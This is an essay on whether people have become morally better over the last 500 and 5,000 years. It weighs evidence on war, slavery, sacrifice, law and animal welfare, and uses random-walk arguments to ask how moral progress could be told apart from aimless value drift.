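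Law and belief did change in response. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and the United Nations adopted a convention against it four years later. Conquerors in earlier centuries often boasted of massacres, whereas modern governments usually deny them. But this does little for the victims. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its data on armed conflict, deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people in 2025. This was the highest number since 1994, largely because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

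### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including war. People have been wrong about this before. Pasquale Cirillo recalls in a passage of *Forecasting* (2020) that in 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, the historian Henry Buckle thought the steady decline of war was obvious to anyone who read European history.

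Pinker's claim is more careful than Buckle's. The economist Michael Spagat says Pinker describes a jagged and reversible decline in violence, most of it since 1945. Pinker attributes the decline to changes in people's circumstances, such as stronger states and more trade, while human nature stays much the same. Some longer records also seem to support a decline. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018) found in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* that the number of conflicts has fallen relative to the world's population.

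Dividing war deaths by the world's population can produce a downward trend even if wars haven't changed. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that this calculation assumes everyone alive adds equally to the world's violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The world's population has grown so much in 200 years that the rate could have fallen while wars stayed as frequent and as large. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that people have become less willing to start wars or keep fighting them, which is closer to what we want to know about their morals.

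Another difficulty is that a few wars account for most of the killing. Half of the wars between states since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. If people's heights varied in the same way and the average stayed the same, Clauset writes, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could pass thousands of the tiny people and conclude that giants no longer existed, just as someone could see a long run of small wars and conclude that very large ones had ended.

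*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why wars differ so much in size. It examines yearly deaths in wars between 1946 and 2008 and finds that fighting grows or shrinks by multiples. In a typical conflict, deaths are about as likely to rise tenfold in the next year as to fall to a tenth. A few wars escalate several times and become enormous. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but the study found no such tendency in wars between states.

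Clauset's 2019 study tested whether the decades after the Second World War were unusually peaceful, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such wars began about every six years before 1940 and about every thirteen years afterwards. Clauset then simulated many histories in which nothing about war changed, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. This lower rate of large wars would have to continue for about another hundred years to be good statistical evidence of a change.

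Cirillo and the essayist Nassim Taleb reached a similar result over a longer span in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts since 1 CE with more than 3,000 victims each. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. These wars seem to arrive at random at a constant average rate. Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses, so they tested whether the finding would hold if a third of their data were missing, and it did. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the average wait between conflicts that kill at least ten million people as 136 years, so seventy years without one is not surprising.

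The political scientist Bear Braumoeller went further and argued that war has not declined at all. According to a passage from his book *Only the Dead* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the typical rate at which states started conflicts, outside the two world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller also found no change in the chance that a small war becomes a very large one. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, if there are 50 wars in the next hundred years, there is a 13% chance that battle deaths in one of them will exceed 1% of humanity.

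Spagat finds Braumoeller fairly convincing on how often wars start, but not on how large they become. Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, failed to find a difference in one respect, and then treated the two sets as identical. Spagat says Braumoeller ignored several recent papers that find a break in the sizes of wars around 1950. He also objects that Braumoeller's forecasts concern wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data.

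This reply seems right, and it limits what the other statistical studies can show. With so few large wars, a test would probably miss a moderate decline. Clauset accepts this and says the results rule out only a dramatic change. He also mentions evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely. He suggests that the world total may hide a real change in one region, because the great powers of Europe stopped fighting one another while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Braumoeller, in an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, said that 70 to 75 more years without a war like the two world wars would give us confidence that something had changed, which implies that nobody could yet be confident either way.

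The latest figures weaken the optimistic view but don't refute it. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, including eight between states, up from two in 2023. Both totals are the highest since its records began in 1946. It estimates that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000, using data from the same Uppsala programme. Either total is about three deaths per 100,000 people. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the Second World War killed about 500 per 100,000 a year, and another war on that scale would outweigh all the quiet years since 1945.

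### Animals

People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. This is about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, estimates that about three quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms, which did not exist in 1500. Animals in these farms typically have little space and grow so fast that many suffer pain or lameness.

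Law and belief, by contrast, have moved toward greater concern for animals. Britain passed its first national law against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822, and the European Union banned the barest kind of cage for laying hens from 2012. Far more people than in 1500 would say that an animal's pain matters morally.

### The belief that morality is declining

Many people would reject the claim of moral progress because they think the people around them are getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examined how common this belief is and whether it is true. It used 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave almost the same result.

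To check the belief that morality is declining, Mastroianni and Gilbert used questions only about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Pollsters had asked about 4.5 million Americans 107 such questions between 1965 and 2020, repeating each one at least ten years later. If the belief were true, the answers should have become worse. They hardly changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation on average.

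"The Illusion of Moral Decline" suggests that people hear mostly bad things about strangers today, while their memories of past wrongs fade. This would make the present look bad and the past look good. If so, people should see no decline during times they cannot remember. In one experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in different years. They saw a decline from their birth year onwards, but none in the forty years before it. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* repeated this experiment, and all four of the findings it tested held up.

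The study weakens one common reason for doubting moral progress, but it provides no direct evidence of progress over 500 years. Its oldest survey is from 1949, and for earlier centuries Mastroianni and Gilbert rely on other scholars' work on slavery, conquest and murder. The study also concerns everyday decency, which people might show to their neighbours while supporting an unjust law. If the survey answers do measure decency, they are evidence against recent improvement as much as against decline, since they stayed flat. Mastroianni and Gilbert do mention one sign of improvement, that people cooperated more often in laboratory games in 2017 than in 1956.

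But when pollsters asked participants about particular groups, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of disabled people and gay people. So someone can believe that manners and honesty have declined since their childhood and still think society is more just than it was in 1500.

### How far the record supports the claim

The evidence is strongest for changes in law. In 1500, most governments permitted slavery or other hereditary bondage, punished religious dissent and gave wives fewer rights than husbands. Most governments today have laws against all three, even if many enforce them badly. There is also good evidence that murder rates fell in several parts of northern Europe between 1600 and 1800, although how far they fell is uncertain. It is unclear whether war has declined, and the evidence to settle the question may not exist for another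 century.

Even if every number were certain, the answer would depend on the moral standard used, including how much weight it gives to animals. Someone who cares mainly about how a society treats its own members will probably see a large improvement in Europe, while someone who thinks later reforms cannot make up for evils as great as the Holocaust and the slave trade may see a decline.

The overall direction also depends on which end year we choose. In 1790 the Atlantic slave trade was near its peak, and in 1944 Germany was murdering Jews on an industrial scale. A careful observer in either year could reasonably have denied that people had become better since 1500. The case for moral progress over 500 years therefore depends heavily on the last two centuries, especially the decades since 1945.

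## Have people become morally better over the last 5,000 years?

Around 3000 BCE, scribes in Mesopotamia and Egypt were developing writing and some of the first states were forming. Rulers then held slaves and probably had servants killed at royal funerals, and every government today forbids both. But nobody recorded how often people killed one another in the Bronze Age, and most peoples left no written records until much later. The case for progress over 5,000 years therefore relies on indirect evidence, much of it from the Middle East.

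### What evidence survives

Archaeologists can count wounds on skeletons, but only those that reached the bone, and a knife in the stomach usually doesn't. Graves are also a biased sample, because rich families could afford tombs that lasted, while soldiers who died on a distant campaign may lie where they fell. Law codes record what a ruler wanted, which may differ from what judges did. Philosophical and religious texts come from a small literate minority, most of them men.

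For peoples without writing, scholars often rely on ethnography, meaning descriptions of foragers and small farming communities by travellers, missionaries and anthropologists. Most date from the last few centuries. By then many such communities had lost land to farmers or colonists, or had come under state control, so they may have been either more violent or less violent than prehistoric people.

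### Violence in the ancient Middle East

*Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) is the largest study of ancient violence in the region. It covers 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from what are now Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. Baten and colleagues looked for weapon wounds and for skull injuries above where a hat brim would sit, because accidents mostly injure the head below that line. They found that 323 people (9.1%) had such injuries.

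| Period | Years BCE | Skeletons | Level of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic (with a few earlier skeletons) | 12,000–4,500 | 1,186 | Low |
| Chalcolithic, or Copper Age | 4,500–3,300 | 581 | Highest |
| Early Bronze Age | 3,300–2,000 | 1,175 | Lower |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2,000–1,550 | 199 | Low |
| Late Bronze Age | 1,550–1,200 | 65 | Uncertain, probably rising |
| Iron Age | 1,200–400 | 333 | Raised, but below the Copper Age |

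The Copper Age peak came as people crowded into the first cities, under early states that were probably too weak to settle disputes. Baten and colleagues connect the later decline with stronger states, written laws and growing trade, though they don't claim to have proved the cause. The decline remained when they accounted for battle sites, royal burials, drought, new weapons and population.

The regional figures weaken this explanation. Two thirds of the skeletons come from Turkey, where the difference in violence between the Copper Age and the Early Bronze Age was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest fall was in the Levant. Mesopotamia, which had the most developed states and laws, supplied only twelve skeletons from the Copper Age, too few to show how violent it was before those states matured.

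Bronze Age states may also have redirected some of the violence towards foreigners. Baten and colleagues suggest this because injuries were more common in the eastern borderlands, where Mesopotamian kings boasted of having campaigned. Sending subjects to kill foreigners instead of one another would have made a king's own cities safer, but it is doubtful that it would have made anyone morally better.

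Violence rose again as drought and invasion broke up the Bronze Age states, and as empires such as Assyria expanded by conquest and mass deportation. The study ends in 400 BCE, and we can't simply extend it with Eisner's homicide rates, because it measures the share of skeletons with injuries, not killings per year. The study does show that violence in one region rose, fell and rose again over several thousand years.

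### Human sacrifice and inequality

King Djer of Egypt, who reigned around 3000 BCE, had more than 300 smaller graves around his tomb at Abydos. Many Egyptologists think that at least some of the people in them died so that they could accompany him. About four centuries later, 74 attendants, nearly all of them women, were buried in a single pit in the royal cemetery at Ur in Mesopotamia.

*Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), a study led by the psychologist Joseph Watts, suggests that human sacrifice was not simply a primitive custom that civilisation gradually removed. It compared 93 traditional Austronesian societies, whose languages spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar, New Zealand and Easter Island. Human sacrifice occurred in 25% of the egalitarian societies, 37% of the moderately stratified ones and 67% of those with the strictest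 class divisions. The victims were often slaves or others of low status, and chiefs or priests usually ordered the killing.

A correlation like this can be misleading because neighbouring societies may have inherited both customs from the same ancestors. Watts and colleagues therefore used a family tree of the languages to model the order in which societies gained and lost each custom. They found that sacrifice made existing class divisions more likely to last and to become strictly hereditary. They think this happened because sacrifice frightened people and made the elite's power look divinely approved.

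The historical sequence is inferred from a model, and Scientific American warned against generalising too far from one group of cultures. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that larger and more organised societies were at first morally better. Some later states banned human sacrifice. Rome's Senate did so in 97 BCE, although Romans went on killing people in the arena for entertainment.

Archaeologists have also measured inequality in these societies, using house size as a rough guide to wealth. They express it as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly everything. For example, a village with nine houses of 50 square metres and one of 150 has a Gini of 0.15. *Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica*, a 2017 study of some sixty sites by the archaeologist Timothy Kohler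 and colleagues, found a median Gini of 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale cultivators and 0.35 for larger farming societies.

In 2025, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues published a much larger study, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, which used more than 47,000 dwellings from over 1,100 sites, spanning more than 10,000 years. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to cultivate plants. It grew where land was scarce and where some settlements came to dominate others. The rise of inequality matters for gradualism because it was a very slow social change that most people today would consider a change for the worse.

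However, Feinman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* that growth made greater inequality possible but did not always produce it. Despite its title, the Field Museum's *Archaeological Data On House Size Indicates That Inequality Is Inevitable* reports that wealth inequality followed no single course. In the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan, for instance, most people seem to have lived in solid, spacious apartment compounds.

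House sizes are a poor measure of the worst kinds of inequality. If a slave slept in the owner's house, archaeologists measuring it would record one large house and miss the slave. Some moral views also don't consider unequal wealth wrong, so a rising Gini coefficient is weaker evidence of moral decline than a pit full of sacrificed attendants.

### Whom did the early laws protect?

The earliest surviving collection of laws is that of Ur-Namma, a Mesopotamian king who ruled around 2100 BCE and claimed to have protected orphans and widows from the powerful. The longest is that of Hammurabi of Babylon, from about 1750 BCE. He also promised that the strong would not oppress the weak, but his penalties depended on the victim's rank.

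| Offence by a free man | Victim of full free status | Commoner | Slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding an eye | He loses his own eye | He pays 60 shekels of silver | He pays half the slave's price |
| Striking a pregnant woman so that she dies | His daughter dies | He pays 30 shekels | He pays 20 shekels |

The laws gave some protection to people with little power. A man could hand over his wife or child to work off a debt, but the creditor had to release them after three years. Yet anyone who sheltered a runaway slave faced death. The daughter in the table had done nothing wrong, but the law treated her death as a loss to her father, equal to the loss he had caused.

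Later laws were not always more humane. Ur-Namma punished many injuries with fines, whereas Hammurabi, three and a half centuries later, ordered mutilation when the victim was of high rank. A collection of Assyrian laws that survives in copies from the eleventh century BCE let a husband whip his wife, tear out her hair and injure her ears. These laws come from different cities, and surviving Babylonian court records hardly ever cite Hammurabi's. Many scholars think he meant his collection partly as a monument to his own justice. It is therefore better evidence of what a king could proudly proclaim than of how courts treated people. Even so, a king who could boast of a law requiring an innocent daughter's death lived among people whose ideas of justice were very different from ours.

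Slavery is older than any of these laws. Some of the first written records, from the city of Uruk shortly before 3000 BCE, appear to list slaves or captives, using signs that combine "man" or "woman" with "foreign land". In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the best-known comparative study, the sociologist Orlando Patterson defines slavery as the permanent and violent domination of people who have been cut off from their families of birth and denied honour. He identified 66 slaveholding societies in a standard sample of 186 cultures worldwide, and concluded that every region had practised slavery at some time. He thought that every group of people alive today probably has ancestors who were slaves or slaveholders.

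Patterson's figure of roughly a third is a share of cultures, not of humanity. Each culture in his sample counts once, whether it had a few hundred members or many millions, and nearly all the large agrarian states had slaves. The sample also includes many societies that Europeans described only in the nineteenth or twentieth century, so it can't show how common slavery was in 3000 BCE. But it suggests that slavery was not peculiar to Greece, Rome or the American South.

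Abolition is the best evidence of moral progress over the last 5,000 years, but slavery was legal for about 4,800 of those years. Someone making the same comparison in 1750 would have found almost no improvement.

### Was there a moral breakthrough in the first millennium BCE?

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers thought that moral ideas had improved much earlier. Just after the Second World War, he argued that thought in China, India, Iran, Israel and Greece had been transformed between 800 and 200 BCE, a period he called the "Axial Age". Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and Plato belong to this period. Jaspers and his successors thought that such thinkers began to judge rulers and customs by principles that applied to everyone, and that this led in time to fairer laws and limits on power.

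Researchers tested the idea with Seshat, a database of past societies. They studied Jaspers's five regions plus Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. For every century over about five thousand years, they recorded whether each region had any of twelve features, such as religious rules about moral conduct, legal limits on rulers and laws that also bound the elite.

Many of these features became common in the five regions in the later first millennium BCE, but many had appeared before. Egypt had several of them centuries earlier. *Šurpu*, a Mesopotamian ritual text from the late second millennium BCE, included a long list of moral offences. *The Seshat History of the Axial Age* (2019) concludes that there was no single Axial Age, and that egalitarian ideals and limits on rulers tended to develop as societies grew larger and more complex.

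Seshat's best-known result on religion was retracted. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse, Patrick Savage and colleagues used the database to argue in *Nature* that gods who punish immorality appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61% of the data on such gods was missing, mostly for smaller societies, and that the analysis had treated these gaps as evidence that the gods were absent. When they left the gaps out, the order reversed. The *Nature* paper was retracted in July 2021, and Whitehouse, Savage and colleagues published a revised version in another journal in June 2022, according to Keio University, where Savage worked.

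The same problem weakens the finding about the Axial Age less. A society without writing may have had egalitarian ideals that nobody recorded, so moral ideas can look more recent than they are. But gaps in the evidence don't explain why scholars found such ideas at earlier dates than Jaspers expected.

Better ideas also did not quickly lead to better conduct. Aristotle, one of the greatest philosophers of the supposed Axial Age, argued that some people were slaves by nature. The Indian emperor Ashoka announced his remorse for a conquest that he said had killed 100,000 people, but he kept the death penalty. In the fourth century CE, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slaveholding outright, but Christians continued to own slaves for another 1,500 years.

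### Has the moral circle narrowed?

Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* argues that people can describe moral progress as a growing circle of concern, from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and finally animals, only by leaving out everything that has dropped out of the circle. Ancient Greeks consulted gods about wars, gave them a share of their food and filled their temples with treasure. Families fed the dead through tubes in their graves. Land belonged in a sense to ancestors and descendants as well as to the living, and a man who sold it to strangers wronged his ancestors and his descendants. Hardly anyone in a modern city behaves like this, and many people can't name their great-grandparents.

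The obvious reply is that we stopped making sacrifices to Apollo because we stopped believing in him. Gwern anticipates this and quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought it was no moral advance to stop executing witches if people had merely learned that there were none. Lewis wrote that you would not call a man humane for setting no mousetraps in a house he believed had no mice.

Lewis's principle, that a change in factual belief is not a moral change, applies to apparent gains as well as apparent losses. If people stopped giving gods moral consideration because they stopped believing in them, this was not a moral loss. By the same reasoning, the end of witch trials was not a moral gain, except where people also came to reject torture or to demand better evidence. Some of the case against slavery and the subordination of women also came from correcting factual errors about what enslaved people and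 women were like, so anyone who uses the principle to excuse the loss of the gods should not count that part as moral progress either.

The dead are a harder case, because no one doubts that they existed or that they had wishes. Gwern points out that courts now limit how long a person can control property after death, and that manufacturers once ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint. People who think only beings with feelings can have interests will answer that the dead lose nothing. But many of us still think it wrong to break a promise to a dying parent, which suggests the dead have not left the circle entirely. Ancient respect for the dead also had victims, including the attendants who died in the service of the dead at Ur. Buchanan and Powell argue that a smaller circle can be an improvement, which seems right in cases like this.

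Unlike the gods, infants have gained moral standing over time. Rome's oldest laws, the Twelve Tables of the fifth century BCE, required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns. Greek parents left unwanted babies outdoors to die. One historian estimated that Athenians may have killed up to 20% of newborn girls, while another thinks the population could not have sustained such a loss. Governments everywhere now treat killing infants as a crime. Gwern adds that the status of abortion has gone back and forth, and that anyone who regards a fetus as a person will see millions of abortions a year as cancelling centuries of progress.

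Judicial torture also rose and fell. Parts of northern Europe had little of it under their own customs, more under Roman rule, less after Rome fell, and more again when later courts revived Roman law. Gwern takes such cycles as a sign that apparent progress may come from choosing which changes to look at. That is a fair warning, but some changes matter more than others. A person choosing which age to be born into, with an equal chance of being anyone alive then, would care a great deal about the end of slavery and very little about neglected temples.

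### Does each age get the values it needs?

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris tries to explain both the rise of hierarchy and its later decline. On an excavation in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris argues that the man held the values of a farming society and the student those of an industrial one.

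Morris divides the last 20,000 years into three stages by how people got their energy. Foragers mostly valued equality and were fairly tolerant of violence. Farmers accepted hierarchy, including men's authority over women, and tolerated less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris attributes these changes to competition, which favoured societies whose values suited their way of getting energy. Farming required a large workforce, a division of labour and peace between neighbours, so farming societies that accepted rulers and ranks tended to outgrow those that didn't.

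If this is right, the modern preference for equality is partly a return to one that foragers already had. It also doesn't prove moral improvement, since Morris thinks each set of values suited its circumstances and ours may soon stop being useful. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that moral progress is real and that people can be right or wrong about what is valuable. The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* reports that she wonders whether Morris believes anything has moral value at all. Her objection is sound as far as it goes, because explaining why farmers accepted slavery does not show that they were right to accept it.

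Other critics dispute the history. The classicist Richard Seaford argues that classical Athens, a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals, is too important to treat as a minor exception. Morris could answer that Athenians excluded women and held many slaves. The novelist Margaret Atwood noticed that Morris had left out herders, and he conceded the point. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that present-day Kenya, which Morris uses as an example of a farming society, belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England. Morris accepts that his three types of society are simplifications, but replies that any explanation has to simplify.

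The house-size evidence supports Morris only in part. Farming societies did become more unequal, but the delay of a thousand years or more suggests that farming alone was not enough to make them so. Farmers seem to have lived for a long time without the steep hierarchies that Morris thinks suited them.

### Why the starting date matters

A comparison that starts in 3000 BCE starts shortly after the period when Middle Eastern skeletons show the most violence, under a king whose servants probably died for his funeral, and when records already mention slaves. Almost any later society with a functioning legal system may look good compared with that. Starting in 8000 BCE would instead mean starting with small communities that had more equal houses and, in the Middle East, fewer head wounds. Some of the later improvement would then be undoing harms that came with cities and kings.

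How low the starting point was depends on how violent people were before states existed, which scholars have debated for decades. "Hawks" believe that war was common throughout prehistory, while "doves" believe that it became common only with farming and states. Pinker, a hawk, averaged 21 archaeological sites and concluded that about 15% of prehistoric people died in warfare. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in *Pinker's List* (2013) that these sites were a selection of unusually violent cases. If archaeologists write mainly about the cemeteries where they find massacres, an average of their reports will overstate the share of people who died in warfare.

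Evidence from recent foragers is just as divided. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies. Lone attackers committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or the execution of a group member. Nearly half of the killings came from a single society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. These findings support the doves on war, but they don't show that foragers were gentle. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa between 1920 and 1955, or about 29 a year per 100,000 people, compared with Eisner's estimate of 19 for sixteenth-century Europe.

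A rate of 29 comes from so few people that two or three more or fewer killings would change it noticeably, and no single group can represent all foragers. But it is enough evidence to make it unsafe to assume that life before the state was peaceful. Slavery, sacrifice and inherited rank were rare among mobile foragers, so they support the claim that early states were a moral low point better than killing in general does.

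Most people in 3000 BCE lived outside these early states, which covered a small part of the Earth's surface. Using the subjects of Djer and the rulers of Uruk to represent humanity therefore leaves out most people. The foragers of Australia had no kings or slave markets then. The catastrophe in their history came almost five thousand years later, with British colonisation after 1788.

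## Would any past look worse simply because we judge it by present values?

We judge slavery by values that we hold partly because earlier generations abolished it. Someone raised in ancient Sparta or on a Virginia plantation would judge by other values, and might conclude that our society had gone wrong. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel imagines a sceptic who thinks that people who accept the main moral views of their time will, almost by definition, prefer them to earlier ones. If the sceptic is right, people in any century could look back and see progress, whether or not there had been any.

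### How aimless change can look like progress

According to Karnofsky, readers often object that changes in morality are just random, and that it is circular to judge the past by today's standards. One reader illustrated the objection by simulating random walks and graphing each walk's distance from its own endpoint. This distance shrank over time, so each walk seemed to be heading for its endpoint, although its steps were random. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008).

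The effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a society has n values, and each takes one random step a year. The steps are independent, with mean zero and variance s², so s is the typical size of a step. The difference between a value today and the same value t years ago is the sum of t steps. When we square that sum, the products of different steps average out to zero, leaving t squared steps that average s² each. The expected squared difference is therefore s²·t. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances in different dimensions add up, so the expected squared distance for all n values is n·s²·t.

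The typical distance is the square root of this, or s·√(n·t). Values 5,000 years ago would be about 3.2 times (√10) as far from ours as values 500 years ago. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of values or the size of the steps.

| Years from today | Typical distance from today's values (500 years = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 |

Drift can even look like accelerating progress. Between 5,000 and 500 years ago, the distance in the table shrinks by about 0.05 per century. In the last 50 years it shrinks by 0.63 per century, about thirteen times as fast, although the yearly steps stay the same size. Huemer's observation that liberal values have spread fastest in recent decades is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least if "liberal" mostly means "like us".

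The calculation equates being different from us with being worse, but few people think their own society is the best possible. Yudkowsky was unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and could easily imagine a future civilisation that regarded them as people and condemned us for not freezing the bodies of those who died in captivity. He thinks this refutes the simplest version of the objection, in which we automatically consider ourselves morally best, but he adds that it does not prove past changes had a direction.

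### What drift would mean for the future

The formula depends only on the number of years between two societies, so it also applies to the future. If values drift, people 500 years from now will be as far from our values as people in the 1520s were. They will probably believe they have progressed beyond us. If we could see them, we might think they had lost much of what matters.

Slower change would delay this loss but not prevent it. Values take about d²/(n·s²) years to drift a distance d, so halving s, the size of each year's step, quadruples the time. Drift that would have taken 500 years would instead take 2,000. Someone who cares about present values may well want the extra 1,500 years, but a slaceholder in the 1520s could have wanted them for the same reason. The delay protects whatever values a society happens to have, and under pure drift values have no tendency to improve that slower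 change could help.

### Good changes and trustworthy processes

Karnofsky told the reader who sent the graph that he had never claimed the present was better overall, and that it might even be worse. He did claim that particular changes, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, are good whenever they happen. Many ancient Greeks accepted some sexual relationships between men that later Christian states punished with death. Someone who reasons as Karnofsky does can call that change a loss, even though it came later.

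This is a good answer to the charge that people call a change progress only because it led to the present. The reader accepted that some changes had been good, but doubted that the process behind them could be trusted. The same process can produce a good change in one situation and a bad one in another. In the reader's example, norms spread for reasons such as sounding good, solving practical problems, making people happier and encouraging them to have children. A norm that failed to solve practical problems might not have lasted long in poor farming villages, while sounding good could matter more in a rich society. That might help people accept homosexuality, and later help spread some norm that sounds equally kind but does harm.

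The reader had in mind Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. How good a norm sounds may be a fair guide to how good it is, until a society selects its norms mainly by how they sound. The reader admitted making up this model on the spot and did not name a harmful change that such a process had caused, so the model shows only what could happen.

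But a gradualist needs more than the possibility that the opposite is true. Anyone who recommends that values keep changing as they have in the past is relying on the process that changed them, whereas Karnofsky only needs to approve of some of its results. A person can be certain that abolition was right and still have no idea whether the next widely accepted moral change will be right.

### Could anything count as evidence of improvement?

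Phil Goetz's *value evolution* makes the stronger claim that nobody can have evidence of moral improvement, even in principle. We have evidence for a belief only if things could have turned out in a way that counted against it. Goetz therefore asks for a scenario in which a whole society thinks that people centuries ago had better values, and goes on thinking so for a hundred years without changing its own. He believes none exists, because a society that judged other values superior would already hold them.

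One reply in the discussion of Goetz's essay was that the same argument would rule out evidence that knowledge has improved. No society can keep its own opinions while thinking that its ancestors' were truer. Yet we plainly know more about disease than people did in 1500. Sauer likewise points out that we judge past science and technology by present criteria, since we have no others.

The comparison shows that Goetz's argument proves too much, but it doesn't show that moral beliefs are as easy to check as scientific ones. Someone who rejects modern physics can still watch an aircraft take off. Another participant in the discussion asked what the moral equivalent of a Saturn V rocket or a 747 would be, and argued that most supposed moral advances resemble the values of some earlier society. Concern for animals, for example, is ancient in Buddhism and Jainism. A third participant answered that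 an old idea may become widely adopted only recently, as equal protection for minorities did.

We can also meet Goetz's challenge directly. Suppose archaeologists found good evidence of a people who lived in conditions much like ours but were far kinder, happier and more prosperous, and who left no record of their moral rules. We could reasonably conclude that their values were better than ours, but we could not adopt them because we would not know what they were. Admirers of Sparta are a real but less clear example. For more than two thousand years, some people have wished they prized courage and discipline as much as the Spartans did, without coming to do so. The Greek belief in a lost golden age is a weaker example still, because it may mean only that people thought their ancestors followed the same standards more closely.

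Goetz is therefore wrong to say that there can be no evidence, but his argument does discredit one popular kind, people's approval of their own values. If people would approve of their values about equally often after centuries of progress and after centuries of drift, their approval is almost no evidence of which occurred.

Sauer also denies that our choice of present standards is arbitrary. If a society of chess players suddenly became poker players, they would have no good reason to call chess the inferior game. But if some players had complained about the rules of chess, tried a few rules from poker and found that these suited more people, they would have learned something. Sauer thinks moral change has been like the second case, with later values growing out of earlier ones.

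Values can grow out of earlier ones without improving, since each step of a random walk also starts where the last one ended. Sauer's argument depends on people's complaints about their old rules. If they changed the rules because of faults they could recognise by their old standards, the new rules have a better claim to be an improvement.

### How to tell progress from drift

Schwitzgebel proposes to test the two theories by surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia. If the Arc of History Theory is right, some values should be "magnetic", meaning that cultures that adopt them rarely abandon them for long. If the Random Walk Theory is right, no value should be especially hard to abandon, and some cultures should trend in the opposite direction from others.

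*The Illusion of Ethical Progress* argues that the more dimensions values have, the harder it is to distinguish a random walk from progress, because the walk is less likely to return to an earlier position. This is true if we look only at the path. If we draw an arrow from the start of any path to its end, the path will seem to follow the arrow. Similarly, someone who knows where values ended up can nearly always find an attractive name for the direction of the change.

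To avoid this mistake, we could fix the direction using an early period and then check whether later changes continued in it. Tracking more values makes this test more reliable, because random changes are less likely to match. Suppose we score how well the changes in two periods match, from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction. Three values drifting at random will score above 0.4 about 30% of the time, while twenty-six will do so only about 2% of the time. A real history could still fail the test on a very important value. Anyone who extrapolated from European conduct on slavery between 1500 and 1790 would have predicted more slavery.

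A weak tendency towards improvement could also be real and go unnoticed for centuries. Suppose that each year a value improves by 0.0002 and also moves up or down at random by 0.01. After 500 years, the improvement adds up to 0.1, while the random changes typically add up to about 0.22 in either direction. After 5,000 years, the improvement is 1.0 and the random changes about 0.71. Slowing down such a society would make its values better only if it reduced the random changes more than the improvement.

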